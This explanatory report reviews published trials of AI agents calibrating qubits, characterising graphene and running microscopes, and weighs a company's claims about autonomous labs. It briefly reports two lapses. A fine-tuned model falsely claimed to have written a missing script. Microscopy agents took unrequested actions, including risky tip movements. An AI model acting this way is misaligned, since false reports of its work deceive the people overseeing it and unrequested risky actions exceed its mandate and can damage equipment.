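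Finally, experts who have not seen the agent's verdict would judge from the raw data whether the sensor held electrons and how strong the evidence was. Gomez and colleagues sealed their expert's conclusion before each session and kept it from the operator too, so the operator could not steer the agent toward it. They also committed in advance to publishing every session, so they could not pick the best one. More than one expert should take part, and they should agree on the grading standard beforehand. When a second expert regraded some of the agents' claims in the graphene study, the two experts gave the same grade on only 65 percent of them, mostly because one was stricter.

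If the agent did no better than the script, the system would belong at Conductor's automated level. If it diagnosed faults that the script could not handle, with few or no interventions, it would meet the debugging part of the autonomous level. Testing whether it can design experiments, which that level also requires, would take extra sessions in which the prompt gives only the aim of finding out whether there are electrons on the chip, and the toolkit contains no ready-made Sommer-Tanner routine.

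## What trials of other laboratory agents have measured

EeroQ and Conductor have not published a success rate, so the best evidence of what such an agent can do comes from research groups that tested similar systems and published the details. They ran their trials on superconducting qubits, graphene devices and an array of atoms.

### Agents that ran quantum experiments before April 2026

A team from Oxford and Toronto let language-model agents run a quantum processor about 16 months before the EeroQ experiment, which Conductor calls "the first proof of concept". *Agents for self-driving laboratories applied to quantum computing* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes the team's system, k-agents, which they tested on three neighboring qubits of a 16-qubit superconducting chip. They gave it 17 ready-made experiments from the laboratory's control software, written calibration procedures,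 and sample plots of good and bad results.

One agent in the system splits a procedure into stages. Other agents translate each stage into code and inspect the resulting plot. The first agent then moves on, repeats the stage with new settings or goes back. It decides from a short report on the current stage, so it does not have to reread the history of a session that may last hours. In a separate test of 80 written instructions, the best model's code called the right experiment in a valid form 97 percent of the time. The scoring did not check whether the settings were sensible.

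The researchers first deliberately mistuned a qubit and asked the k-agents system to recalibrate it. To find the qubit's frequency, the system ran a Ramsey measurement, which applies two pulses and records how the outcome oscillates as the delay between them grows. The plot showed too few oscillations for a good estimate, so the system extended the delay, repeated the measurement and then tuned the pulses.

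A harder task was to find settings for a two-qubit gate. The gate depends on how two neighboring qubits interact, which changes when they are driven with microwaves of the right frequency and strength. The researchers gave k-agents a written description of how they would search by hand, raising the power or moving closer to the qubits' frequencies after a success and doing the opposite after a failure. Limited to 100 experiments, k-agents found a working combination in three hours, for less than $5 in model fees. The researchers plotted the agents' choices over a map from a separate overnight scan, which the agents had not seen.

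K-agents then entangled all three qubits and measured the quality of the result, which Cao and colleagues say matches what human scientists achieve. They make a weaker claim about efficiency, reasoning that the models inspect plots more slowly than people but write code faster, so their overall efficiency is comparable.

Conductor's phrase is therefore wrong if it means the first time an agent ran experiments on quantum hardware. The journal *Patterns* published the k-agents paper in September 2025, seven months before the EeroQ announcement. Conductor probably knew of the work, because its chief executive co-wrote the QCalEval paper, which also lists Cao and Zhang first. The phrase may be right if it refers only to electrons on helium, since nobody appears to have reported an agent working with them before. But k-agents had already recognized an inadequate measurement and corrected its settings,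 and EeroQ and Conductor do not report that their agent has done this.

### A 112-qubit chip in 4.7 hours

In Beijing, Xu and colleagues tried their *Vibe Calibration* agent on a far larger superconducting chip, with 112 qubits. They first developed its instructions on two smaller devices. On a one-qubit device, the agent wrote the measurement code while an expert reviewed every plot, and a language model condensed the successful steps into written skills. On a 16-qubit chip, the agent followed these skills by itself and asked a remote expert for help when it met an unfamiliar error. Each solution was then added to the skills.

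The skills include tests for particular mistakes. For example, once the agent has a candidate frequency for a qubit, it drives the qubit at different strengths and compares how fast the qubit oscillates between its states. Doubling the strength should double the speed. If the speed rises about fourfold instead, the qubit is absorbing two photons at a time, which means the frequency is wrong, and the agent goes back to look for another. The agent makes such decisions from fitted numbers, whereas a system built around Ising Calibration uses a picture of the plot.

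The session took 4.7 hours. The agent obtained a valid energy lifetime, which is how long a qubit holds its energy, for 108 of the 112 qubits, while an expert working on the same chip did so for all 112. The median lifetime was 96.2 microseconds for the agent and 95.7 for the expert.

The agent's median coherence time was 7.9 microseconds, and the expert's was 14.4. Each of these qubits has a magnetic setting at which small fluctuations barely affect its frequency. The expert tuned every qubit to that point, and the agent only came near it. Xu and colleagues reasonably attribute the difference to the choice of operating point rather than a defect in the chip, but finding that point is part of calibration. Qubits run at the agent's settings would lose their quantum state almost twice as fast as at the expert's.

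In another test, the team calibrated eight qubits three times and switched the whole system off and on between runs. The frequencies agreed to within about 120 kilohertz, so on healthy qubits the agent's results are at least repeatable.

### What lies behind the speedup

The headline speedup of four to five times compares the agent's 4.7 hours with an estimated 18 to 24 hours for an expert. A smaller test on 16 qubits of the same chip timed one expert, who took 3.8 hours, about six times as long as the agent's 0.6. Their results agreed on 14 of the 16 qubits.

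Neither comparison includes a fixed script. The team attributes the speedup mainly to the agent running without pauses and diagnosing anomalies in under a second. A script would also run without pauses, so it might have produced much of the same speedup.

The published transcript of the 112-qubit run makes this more plausible. It starts after automated scripts had chosen the magnetic settings, a slow step. The operator told the agent to run the laboratory's existing scripts and not to write its own. The agent then ran five of them in sequence, to find the frequencies, tune the pulses, test the readout, and measure the lifetimes and then the coherence times.

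The fifth script failed on all 25 qubits of one group. The agent tried to repeat the measurement with a shorter delay, but it could not get its new script onto the control computer and ended the session with the fault unresolved. Xu and colleagues trace the failure to readout or hardware conditions in that group. They acknowledge that a human still needs to diagnose faults that the skills don't cover.

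The agent also accepted a result it should have questioned. It marked the coherence fits of all 83 remaining qubits as good, although the median coherence time in one group was 3,433 microseconds. A qubit's coherence time cannot exceed twice its energy lifetime, and the median lifetime in that run was about 70 microseconds. Unless the log has the wrong units, many of those fits were meaningless. QCalEval found the same bias towards success in models reading plots, whereas this agent works from numbers.

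The transcript also contains only 83 accepted coherence fits, compared with 102 in the main results, so the final figures presumably include later measurements or a new analysis. The 4.7 hours include time someone spent reconnecting cables by hand. The team's phrase "no human intervention" can therefore apply only to the decisions, and people had already made some of those when they wrote the scripts.

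The study also found that the public version of Nvidia's agent blueprint, as of May 2026, contained general procedures for planning and retrying experiments, but its folder for laboratory knowledge was empty and every bundled experiment used simulated data. Xu and colleagues were explaining why they had not used a rival system as a baseline, so they had a reason to stress its gaps. Still, if EeroQ and Conductor started from that blueprint, they had to supply the instrument connections and the knowledge of the chip.

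### An agent and an expert with a sealed answer

Later measurements usually show when a pulse is badly tuned, but they may not show when a conclusion about an unfamiliar material is wrong. Gomez and colleagues at Stanford therefore compared their agent, HERA, with an expert who had sealed his conclusions beforehand. HERA runs on Anthropic's Claude models. Anthropic supported the work with an award but had no part in the study's design or analysis.

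The question was how the sheets were stacked in two graphene devices, one with three layers and one with four. In a three-layer device, the third sheet lines up with the first in ABA stacking and is offset from both other sheets in ABC stacking. Physicists want ABC stacking because it can show superconductivity and other unusual states, but it can change to the more stable ABA stacking during fabrication.

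HERA received a short brief, data sheets on the device and instruments, and a library of worked examples, papers, analysis tools and 29 guides, the guides running to about 45,000 words in total. It chose the measurements and their ranges, wrote the code and drew the conclusion. In the main measurement, graphene's resistance oscillates as the magnetic field B changes, with a steady frequency when plotted against 1/B. At the density HERA used, ABC stacking should produce one frequency, 18.0 tesla, and ABA stacking should produce two, 2.3 and 15.7 tesla.

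HERA found a single frequency near 16 tesla. This looks closer to ABA, but the density was uncertain by about 10 percent and the two candidates differ by only 13 percent. The lower ABA frequency would have settled the matter. The number of oscillations that a sweep contains is

N = F × (1/B₁ − 1/B₂)

where F is the frequency and B₁ and B₂ are the lowest and highest fields. For F = 2.3 and a sweep from 1.6 to 5 tesla, N is about 0.98. One oscillation is too few to identify, so HERA counted the lower frequency as unresolved and not as absent, as its guides require.

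HERA then switched to measuring how quickly the oscillations weaken as the device warms, which gives the effective mass of the charge carriers. The result was 0.049 electron masses. The model in its library predicted 0.060 for ABA and 0.11 for ABC, so HERA concluded ABA. The expert's sealed conclusion was the same, with the same level of confidence. The operator requested a finer sweep before anyone opened the seal, and it did resolve the lower frequency.

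HERA also matched the expert on the four-layer device, where it worked for 12.9 hours with no human messages. The three-layer session took 16.2 active hours and included one intervention over a safety concern before the conclusion. Model fees were $196 and $265.

Two matches out of two are encouraging, but at 95 percent confidence they are compatible with a true agreement rate as low as 22 percent. Both devices also had the more stable kind of stacking, so an agent that always gave that answer would have scored just as well. The measurements and reasoning are better evidence than the score, and the expert graded those too. After reading the four-layer session, he would have given HERA control of the cryostat and then read its draft. The three-layer session also reached the right answer, but he would still have checked every decision next time.

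During development, HERA ran three sessions with identical instructions on another three-layer device, and its conclusions varied between ABA and ABC. On that device, the equipment could not resolve the low frequency that would have distinguished the two.

### How much the written guides contribute

Gomez and colleagues tested how much HERA's success depended on its library by removing everything except the analysis software and running the four-layer device again with two models, Fable 5 and Opus 5. With the full library, both models reached the expert's answer, though Opus 5 with less confidence. Without it, Opus 5 gave the wrong stacking order. Fable 5 gave the right one, but the expert rejected two of its four lines of evidence.

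The agents planned sensible measurements with or without the guides. Without the guides, they stopped after about four hours with too little data to support their claims. In all five sessions on this device, the agents misread a pair of resistance peaks that no guide covered. When they had the guides, they based their conclusions about stacking on other evidence, so the misreading did less harm.

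Each live session occupies a cryostat for hours, so the team also ran 300 simulated continuations of one session. Six models from Anthropic and OpenAI each planned the main magnetic-field measurement, with and without the guides. A program scored each plan from 0 to 1 on whether the measurement could distinguish the stacking orders, and gave zero to any plan longer than eight hours. The guides improved the average score of every model, by 0.43 overall. They also reduced the median planned time from 5.5 to 4.4 hours.

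Much of that gain may come from a single tip, to space the field values evenly in 1/B. The 21 plans that used this spacing without the guides averaged 0.97, as good as the plans made with them. For one measurement, a laboratory might get most of the benefit without all 45,000 words, but it would have to know in advance which tip matters.

Training can damage an agent's ability to follow new instructions. Xu and colleagues trained two copies of a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model. One learned from 120 examples, each an operator-approved action with the events leading up to it, and the other from 8,796 short facts, rules and code snippets. The team then gave both copies a skill for a different chip. The copy trained on actions followed it fully in five of six sessions and almost fully in the sixth. The copy trained on facts did not follow it fully in any of its five sessions, and sometimes returned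 to the old chip's procedure. When the operator pressed it about a missing script, it falsely claimed to have written one earlier.

The two training runs also differed in other settings, so the type of example may not be the whole explanation. The result is a reason to test separately whether an agent built on Ising Calibration obeys a laboratory's own procedures, because Nvidia trained the model on questions and answers about plots.

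### A search that first gave the wrong answer

The fourth HERA test involved a new problem and a different refrigerator. The device was two-layer graphene next to tungsten diselenide, and the expert already knew that it superconducts, or carries current without resistance, in a narrow range of gate voltages. He spent a few hours writing data sheets for the new equipment and a guide to finding superconductivity. HERA, running on Claude Opus 4.8, then had to find the superconducting region and measure its properties.

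The first session lasted almost 23 hours, took ten interventions and reached no conclusion. The team then added the expected location of superconductivity to the guide. In the second session, HERA stopped searching just short of the right region and concluded that the device did not superconduct. The operator sent one message pointing out that part of the voltage range was still unexplored, and HERA then extended the search and found superconductivity.

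This led to the more important correction, a new instruction in the guide for HERA to cover the whole accessible range before concluding that something was absent. HERA found superconductivity in both of the next two sessions, but a person still ran each piece of measurement code it wrote.

HERA ran the measurements itself only in the last two sessions. In one, the operator intervened three times and ended the session early, and HERA drew a cautious conclusion. In the other, HERA ran for 12.6 hours without intervention, reported superconductivity at its highest confidence level and measured how the critical current changed with temperature. Its values were within about a factor of two of those from a reference session that involved the operator.

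Gomez and colleagues summarize this as HERA finding and characterizing superconductivity autonomously after two corrections. This is accurate, but it rests mainly on one session, and the first correction told the agent roughly where to look. The agent's wrong answer in the second session also went against the usual bias towards success. An agent working on a helium chip could make the same mistake if its Barrier sweep were too narrow.

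### Ninety days of routine calibration

*Agent-Based Autonomous Calibration and Control of a Neutral-Atom Quantum Processor* (Guo, Ye and colleagues, 2026) reports on an agent that worked in a Beijing laboratory for 90 days, whereas the trials described above lasted hours or days. The processor holds rubidium atoms in a grid of focused laser beams and uses other lasers to control their quantum states. The lasers drift, so the same calibrations must be done repeatedly, and the controls are spread over several computers.

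The team gave the agent 12 skills, seven for operating instruments and five for calibration, and connected it to the laboratory's existing control software. To align a laser beam, for instance, the agent measures how strongly the beam shifts the atoms' frequencies in each row and column. It then moves a motorized mirror by a small step and measures again, repeating until the shift is even across the grid. Separate software limits the size of each step. The agent judges whether a result meets the written criteria and decides whether to repeat a calibration or go on to the next.

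Experimenters started the work with instructions, approved anything outside the documented procedures and reviewed every change to the skills. The log contains 877 tasks, or about ten a day. Some were complete rounds of calibration and others were single readings. The total includes tasks classed as accepted, inconclusive, failed or not judged. Guo and colleagues say they did not compare the agent's decisions, speed or demand on people's time with ordinary operation. The deployment therefore shows that a laboratory can keep such an agent in regular use for three months, but not how much work the agent saved.

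The agent showed good judgment when it found the cooling laser 107 megahertz away from its proper frequency during a routine check. Without being told to, it took a second reading seven seconds later and found the laser 565 megahertz away, while the other lasers had hardly moved. The agent could not tell why, so it asked the experimenters, one of whom had been adjusting the laser by hand. If the agent had assumed that the laser was faulty or still settling, it would have been wrong, and it could not have discovered the mistake from the readings alone.

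Other problems came from missing instructions. When the agent wrote its own analysis script, it sometimes reported a failed experiment because a single curve fit had failed. Its verdicts became stable after the team told it to use the laboratory's existing routine, which retries a fit from different starting points. The agent also took several minutes to prepare a scan and kept stopping to ask which settings to change, until the team explained each setting in the skill.

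### Start-up by physics-based rules

A laboratory can also automate calibration without a general agent. Q-CTRL reports that its calibration software started up a 21-qubit processor with no prior information. The software relies on rules that specialists derive from the physics of the device. They know what a qubit's response should look like, so they can specify in advance what to measure next for each kind of result.

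Physics-based rules are as consistent as any fixed routine, but they apply only to devices whose physics someone has built into them. An expert adapted HERA from stacking order to superconductivity in a few hours by writing documents, without changing the agent. A comparable change to physics-based rules would require new programming.

Aegiq, which builds quantum computers that use particles of light, reports using Nvidia's Ising for calibration. Its choice of model is closer to that of the EeroQ demonstration, though its hardware is quite different. Both reports come from companies describing their own technology, so they warrant the same caution as the April press release.

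### The trials side by side

The table covers the four research trials and the EeroQ demonstration.

| | k-agents | Vibe Calibration | HERA | Neutral-atom agent | EeroQ and Conductor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Device | Three qubits of a 16-qubit superconducting chip | 112-qubit superconducting chip | Three graphene devices | Array of rubidium atoms | Electron-on-helium test chip |
| What people supplied | 17 coded experiments, procedures, search advice | Skills, measurement scripts | Brief, data sheets, guides, analysis tools | 12 skills, existing control software | One prompt, Conductor's toolkit |
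| What the agent decided | When to repeat a stage, which gate settings to try | Whether to accept, retry or drop each qubit | Measurements, ranges and conclusion | Whether results passed, mirror steps, next calibration | Whether trapping had worked, perhaps the settings |
| Human interventions | People set each of the three tasks | None reported except reconnecting cables | 0 or 1 before each stacking conclusion, 0 to 10 per superconductivity session | People started tasks and handled exceptions | None reported during the measurements |
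| Baseline | Overnight scan for the gate search | Expert on the same chip | Expert's sealed conclusions, agent without guides | None | None published |
| Result | Working two-qubit gate in 3 hours | Valid lifetimes for 108 qubits in 4.7 hours | Matched the expert on both trial devices, found superconductivity | 877 logged tasks in 90 days | Detected and moved electrons in several runs |
| Failures | First frequency measurement inadequate, then corrected | Shorter coherence times, one group of 25 qubits unresolved | One false negative, misread resistance peaks | Good data sometimes reported as failed | None reported |

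Most of the differences in duration come from the devices. HERA needed many hours because sweeping a magnetic field is slow, no matter who plans it. The 112-qubit chip allowed the agent to measure up to 28 qubits at once, so it could finish far more measurements in less time. The devices also determine how serious a mistake is. Cao and colleagues point out that an agent that fails on a superconducting chip can usually try again. A powerful laser or a leaking gate can do real damage, so HERA and the neutral-atom agent have good reason to stop and ask. On a helium chip, a wrong voltage may lose the electrons, but firing the filament can replace them.

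The agent's own contribution is easiest to see in comparisons that kept the device the same. The expert in Beijing got longer coherence times than the agent from the same qubits. On one four-layer graphene device, the same Claude models argued better with the guides than without them. The neutral-atom agent's verdicts became stable once it had to use an established analysis routine. These differences came from how the agent made its decisions or from what people had written down for it.

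No comparison of this kind exists for the EeroQ chip, so the agent's result there could reflect a capable agent, an easy task or both. The task was probably easier than most of those in the table. To detect trapped electrons, the agent had to recognize whether a signal was present. HERA had to distinguish two kinds of graphene whose main frequencies differed by 13 percent, and notice that its first measurement was not enough to do so.

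## Which laboratory work an agent can take over and which remains

Conductor presents the April experiment as a sign of how quantum laboratories in general will work. An agent can do the same elsewhere only if software controls the experiment, results arrive within minutes, and a plot shows whether a run succeeded. Even then, the agent will speed up the work only if human attention currently limits the pace. Detecting electrons on a cold helium chip probably meets the first three conditions, but many physics experiments do not.

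### What software can control

Superconducting qubits are a favorable case for an agent because, as Yankelevich and colleagues point out, software controls almost the whole experiment once the chip is packaged and cold. They divide the work into modeling, chip design, fabrication, cryogenic and microwave engineering, and calibration and measurement. AI can also help with modeling and design, since people already do those on computers, but someone still has to make the chip and connect it.

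Eichinger describes this physical work in a newsletter. A physicist makes the chip in a cleanroom and tests parts of it at room temperature, because cooling a device that doesn't work wastes a week. The chip then needs a shielded package, and the refrigerator needs wiring, filters, amplifiers and leak tests. If the refrigerator doesn't reach its working temperature, the physicist has to warm it up, find the fault and try again, which takes several more days.

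Physical work can also become necessary in the middle of a measurement. *Unmodeled states and uncertain action outcomes in agentic scanning tunneling microscopy* (Cheng, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of agents on a microscope that images atoms with a sharp metal tip. The operator has to reshape the tip with voltage pulses or gentle contact until the images are clear. Agents did this twice without help after the initial prompt, in 71 and 116 minutes. In another run, an agent spent 222 minutes without finding a clean area of the sample, then stopped and suggested replacing or reshaping the tip. A person instead turned the sample holder 120 degrees, which the software could not do, and the agent then finished in 29 minutes.

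### How long results take

A measurement on a superconducting qubit takes from a few seconds to tens of minutes. The main measurement in the graphene trials by Gomez and colleagues typically takes many hours. *Autonomous Quantum Transport Measurements of 2D Semiconductors by an AI Agent* (Bauer, Whalen and colleagues, 2026) describes campaigns of up to six days on atomically thin semiconductors, in which one measurement can take hours or days. An ordinary agent session might end before the data arrive, so a separate program waits for them and then starts a new agent to do the analysis.

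An agent can run slow experiments, but its speed at reading plots hardly matters in them. The benefit is that nobody has to be present when a sweep ends at three in the morning. Mistakes also waste more time, since one badly chosen sweep can take up a day.

### When a plot is not enough

In one microscope test, the researchers deliberately bent a tip without telling the agent. The agent noticed current spikes over a smooth area and suggested that the tip had a second point, but never realized it was bent. A human operator could not get a fully clear image with that tip either, so the measurements may not have contained enough information to identify the fault. When the motor that moves the tip jammed, an agent unaware of the jam guessed that the tip had moved off the crystal and commanded longer moves.

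Even when the data contain the answer, an agent can see a signal that is not there. Isogawa, Okabe and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Agentic AI for Scientific Reasoning in Autonomous Quantum Sensing Experiments*, using scans of single nitrogen-vacancy centers, which are defects in diamond that respond to microwaves of a particular frequency. The models had to decide whether each of 96 scans showed this resonance, and 72 of the scans did not.

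Given only the data and the pulse sequence, GPT-5.5 reported a resonance in 15 percent of the empty scans at its lowest reasoning setting and in 53 percent at its highest. When the prompt also gave basic facts about the setup and required the model to calculate the expected signal first, the rate stayed below 4 percent for all three models at every setting. This is an easy safeguard to add for a known measurement, but it helps less with an unfamiliar effect because there may be no theory for calculating the expected signal.

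### Whether people set the pace

Conductor Quantum writes that human attention and sleep determine how long each cycle takes in a traditional laboratory. Isogawa and colleagues think this may be true of diamond experiments, where the scarce resource is a specialist who can keep watching. Yankelevich and colleagues found that data collection sets the pace instead in their superconducting qubit experiments, because the measurements run one after another. Agents there usually take longer than experienced researchers.

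The agents still save researchers' time. One monitored a loop of 200 measurements for 12 hours overnight. On the simpler qubits, researchers stepped in to improve only four of 40 target measurements. An agent that takes twice as long as a person on each task, but works 24 hours a day instead of eight, would finish in two-thirds of the time.

### Conductor's scaling claim

Conductor is right that calibration by hand does not scale. Even at one afternoon each, 1,000 devices would take one person about four working years. Large processors therefore need automation, but that does not make agents essential, as Conductor claims it does. An agent is useful mainly when the automation fails. In Conductor Quantum's own project with 64 silicon devices, a fixed search algorithm took less than an hour per device on average, while the company says experts had needed days. At one hour each, 1,000 devices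 would take six weeks of continuous running. *First Practical Experiences Integrating Quantum Computers with HPC Resources* (2025) reports that a 20-qubit computer ran for more than 100 days with automatic recalibration and no human intervention.

Calibrating many qubits at once helps up to a point. Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantitative Rules for Parallel Calibration and Drift-Resilient Maintenance*, estimate that a full set of single-qubit calibrations can take 30 minutes per qubit, or 50 hours for 100 qubits in sequence. They found that when N tasks run together, the time per task is

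U = b + (T − b) / N

where T is the time for one task alone and b is the overhead that each extra task adds, such as preparing pulses and transferring data. However large N becomes, U cannot fall below b. This limits the speedup to about 29 times for single-qubit calibrations and 20 times for two-qubit ones.

The work grows faster than the number of devices if each new device disturbs all the others. Ten devices form 45 pairs to check, and 1,000 form 499,500. Most chips need fewer checks because a qubit mainly affects its neighbors, so the number of links grows roughly in proportion to the number of qubits. For example, the 66-qubit chip that Wu and colleagues used has 109 couplers, the elements that link neighboring qubits.

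Nearby couplers still interfere with each other when the software calibrates them at the same time. The average control error was 0.91 percent for couplers two steps apart, compared with 0.54 percent for couplers calibrated alone. The team therefore keeps simultaneous calibrations at least four steps apart, so some have to wait. The software calibrates both qubits before the gate that links them, so a later change in either qubit can mean repeating the gate's calibration.

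Drift also limits how long calibration can take. The coupling strength used for two-qubit gates typically drifts enough in one hour to use up about 7 percent of the error the team allows. If the error grows steadily, it reaches the full allowance after about 15 hours, long before a 50-hour calibration would end.

### How much time a whole project saves

If measuring and interpreting take a fraction f of a project's time and become s times faster, the whole project becomes faster by a factor of

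S = 1 / [(1 − f) + f / s]

The table uses s = 5, the upper end of the estimated four- to fivefold speedup for the 112-qubit chip. The last column shows the limit if measurement took no time.

| Share of time spent measuring and interpreting | Project speedup if this part runs 5 times faster | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.25 | 1.3 |
| 60% | 1.9 | 2.5 |
| 90% | 3.6 | 10 |

No survey appears to have measured these shares across quantum laboratories, but partial figures exist. Yankelevich and colleagues say an experienced researcher needs about a day to characterize a set of fixed-frequency qubits and a week for tunable ones. Calibrating a novel experiment with many qubits can take months and thousands of preliminary measurements. Sigl (2026) writes in *Automated Qubit Bring-up with LabOne Q* that each new chip takes days to cool and then hours to measure.

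If cooling takes three days, one day of measurement takes up 25 percent of the total time, and five days take up about 60 percent. Months of calibration on an already cold chip could take up more than 90 percent. Counting design and fabrication would lower all three shares. The formula also assumes that each step starts only after the previous one ends, so a researcher who makes the next chip while an agent measures the current one would gain more than the formula predicts.

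*Q-CTRL survey reveals R&D community wishlist for quantum hardware* (Biercuk, 2022) reports that experimentalists named better automation of tune-up and calibration as their greatest need. Q-CTRL sells such software. The survey did not report how many hours tune-up and calibration take.

An agent has less to offer a quantum computer that is already in service. According to VTT's *Calibration of the Quantum Computers* (2026), the Finnish research center's Q50 computer is unavailable for about five hours a day while it runs two scheduled calibrations. Eliminating them entirely would give users only about a quarter more time, and an agent that ran the same sequence at the same speed would not give them any more.

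### Conductor's plan for the rest of the laboratory

Conductor also wants to automate the work around an experiment. Its blog post describes wiring diagrams for each refrigerator, an inventory that orders replacement parts, schedules that update themselves, and reminders to fill the nitrogen trap. The system would also log every action and measurement in a searchable record, so that the lab keeps researchers' knowledge after they leave. The April demonstration included none of these planned features.

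Ordinary software can already handle bookings and stock. An agent could also use the records to explain a bad measurement. In Conductor's example, the system would link a failed calibration to a warm refrigerator and recommend cleaning the trap or calling for service.

Two other experiments show why such records would help. In Arai's diamond study, the signal jumped by 2.9 percent when someone switched on the room lights. The neutral-atom agent in Beijing could not explain a shifting laser frequency because it had no information that an experimenter was adjusting the laser by hand. A log of people's actions could have explained both, but only if people kept it up to date. Someone would still have to fill the trap and move the cables.

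### Running a protocol and choosing a question

Most agents have worked on questions that people chose, using methods that people already knew. *Evaluating large language model agents for automation of atomic force microscopy* (Mandal, Soni and colleagues, 2025) describes an early test in which agents attempted 100 tasks on a real atomic force microscope, an instrument that maps a surface by moving a fine probe across it. The best model, GPT-4o, succeeded in 65 percent of the tasks. It succeeded in 88 percent of those that needed only the instrument's documentation, but 33 percent of those that needed only data analysis.

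These models date from 2024, so the scores are weak evidence about current ones, but two of the study's other findings are still useful. Models that did well on written questions about materials could do poorly at operating the instrument, so a laboratory should test an agent on its own equipment. Agents also sometimes did things that nobody had requested, which the researchers call "sleepwalking". The study's preprint, *Autonomous Microscopy Experiments through Large Language Model Agents*, describes an agent that moved the tip in risky ways when told only to change the probe.

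An unrequested action can also be good science. Isogawa and colleagues asked their agent to find a suitable diamond defect, measure how long it kept its quantum state, and look for signs of carbon-13 nuclei nearby. In one 18.9-hour run, the agent found a weak sign of them and added a different pulse sequence to check it. The new data showed a response close to the timing expected for carbon-13, which the agent reported as a likely signature.

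In another run, a person had to suggest to the agent that an error in its frequency calibration could have shifted its results. The researchers then gave three models the records from that run and counted how often each raised this possibility. GPT-5.4 did so in 7 to 20 of 100 attempts, depending on its reasoning setting, and the newer GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 16 to 55. This is a rapid improvement, but even the best setting missed the explanation almost half the time. More reasoning generally helped on this test, although it had produced more false resonances in the scans.

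In Arai's study, agents also chose the question. People built the apparatus, set its safety limits and asked for a problem in information science that could be tested with the spins in the diamond. One agent rejected 75 proposals from other agents over about 30 hours before it accepted a revised one. The question was how many calibration measurements are needed to predict how a group of spins responds to any sequence of up to L microwave pulses, when each spin responds slightly differently. The agent proved that the answer is L² + 1, or 10 for three pulses. The accepted proposal had shown only that 91 would be enough.

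The same agent rejected the first design for an experiment because ordinary interpolation would have predicted the same results as the new rule. In the final version, the new rule predicted a signal of 39.7 ± 1.3 in the study's units, the interpolation methods predicted zero, and the measured value was 40.0 ± 0.4.

Agents have therefore chosen a question and answered it, which only people had done before. However, their result is a mathematical rule about calibration, and they tested it on one diamond with sequences of up to three pulses. To establish an unexpected physical effect, they would also have to rule out causes that nobody had listed in advance and repeat the measurement on other samples. HERA's superconductivity result does not show that agents can do this, because the expert already knew that the device superconducts.

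### Severin's prediction

In EeroQ's April press release, Brandon Severin predicts that machines working independently will make the greatest breakthroughs in quantum computing. Arai's study is the best evidence for this, because agents produced a new result and drew no conclusion from a favorable run that failed its controls. The models are also improving quickly. Severin told mHUB that the range of settings is very large, and software can explore far more of it than a person can. The MIT group often has to measure many nearly identical chips to find the best one, and agents could let it measure more.

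The main reason for doubt is that progress often depends on a better device. EeroQ achieved strong coupling between an electron and a photon with a smaller trap and a redesigned resonator, which no amount of extra measurement on the old device would have produced. An agent might propose such a design, but people would still have to make and cool the chip. Yankelevich and colleagues add that published papers contain only a tiny fraction of an experiment's data, mostly from the final successes. Models therefore have little data on how experiments fail, although the logs that Conductor plans to keep could help.

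An agent could plausibly make a breakthrough in theory, calibration or chip design. Severin's claim that machines will do so independently is harder to support, because the agents in all these experiments relied on people to build the equipment and prepare the samples.
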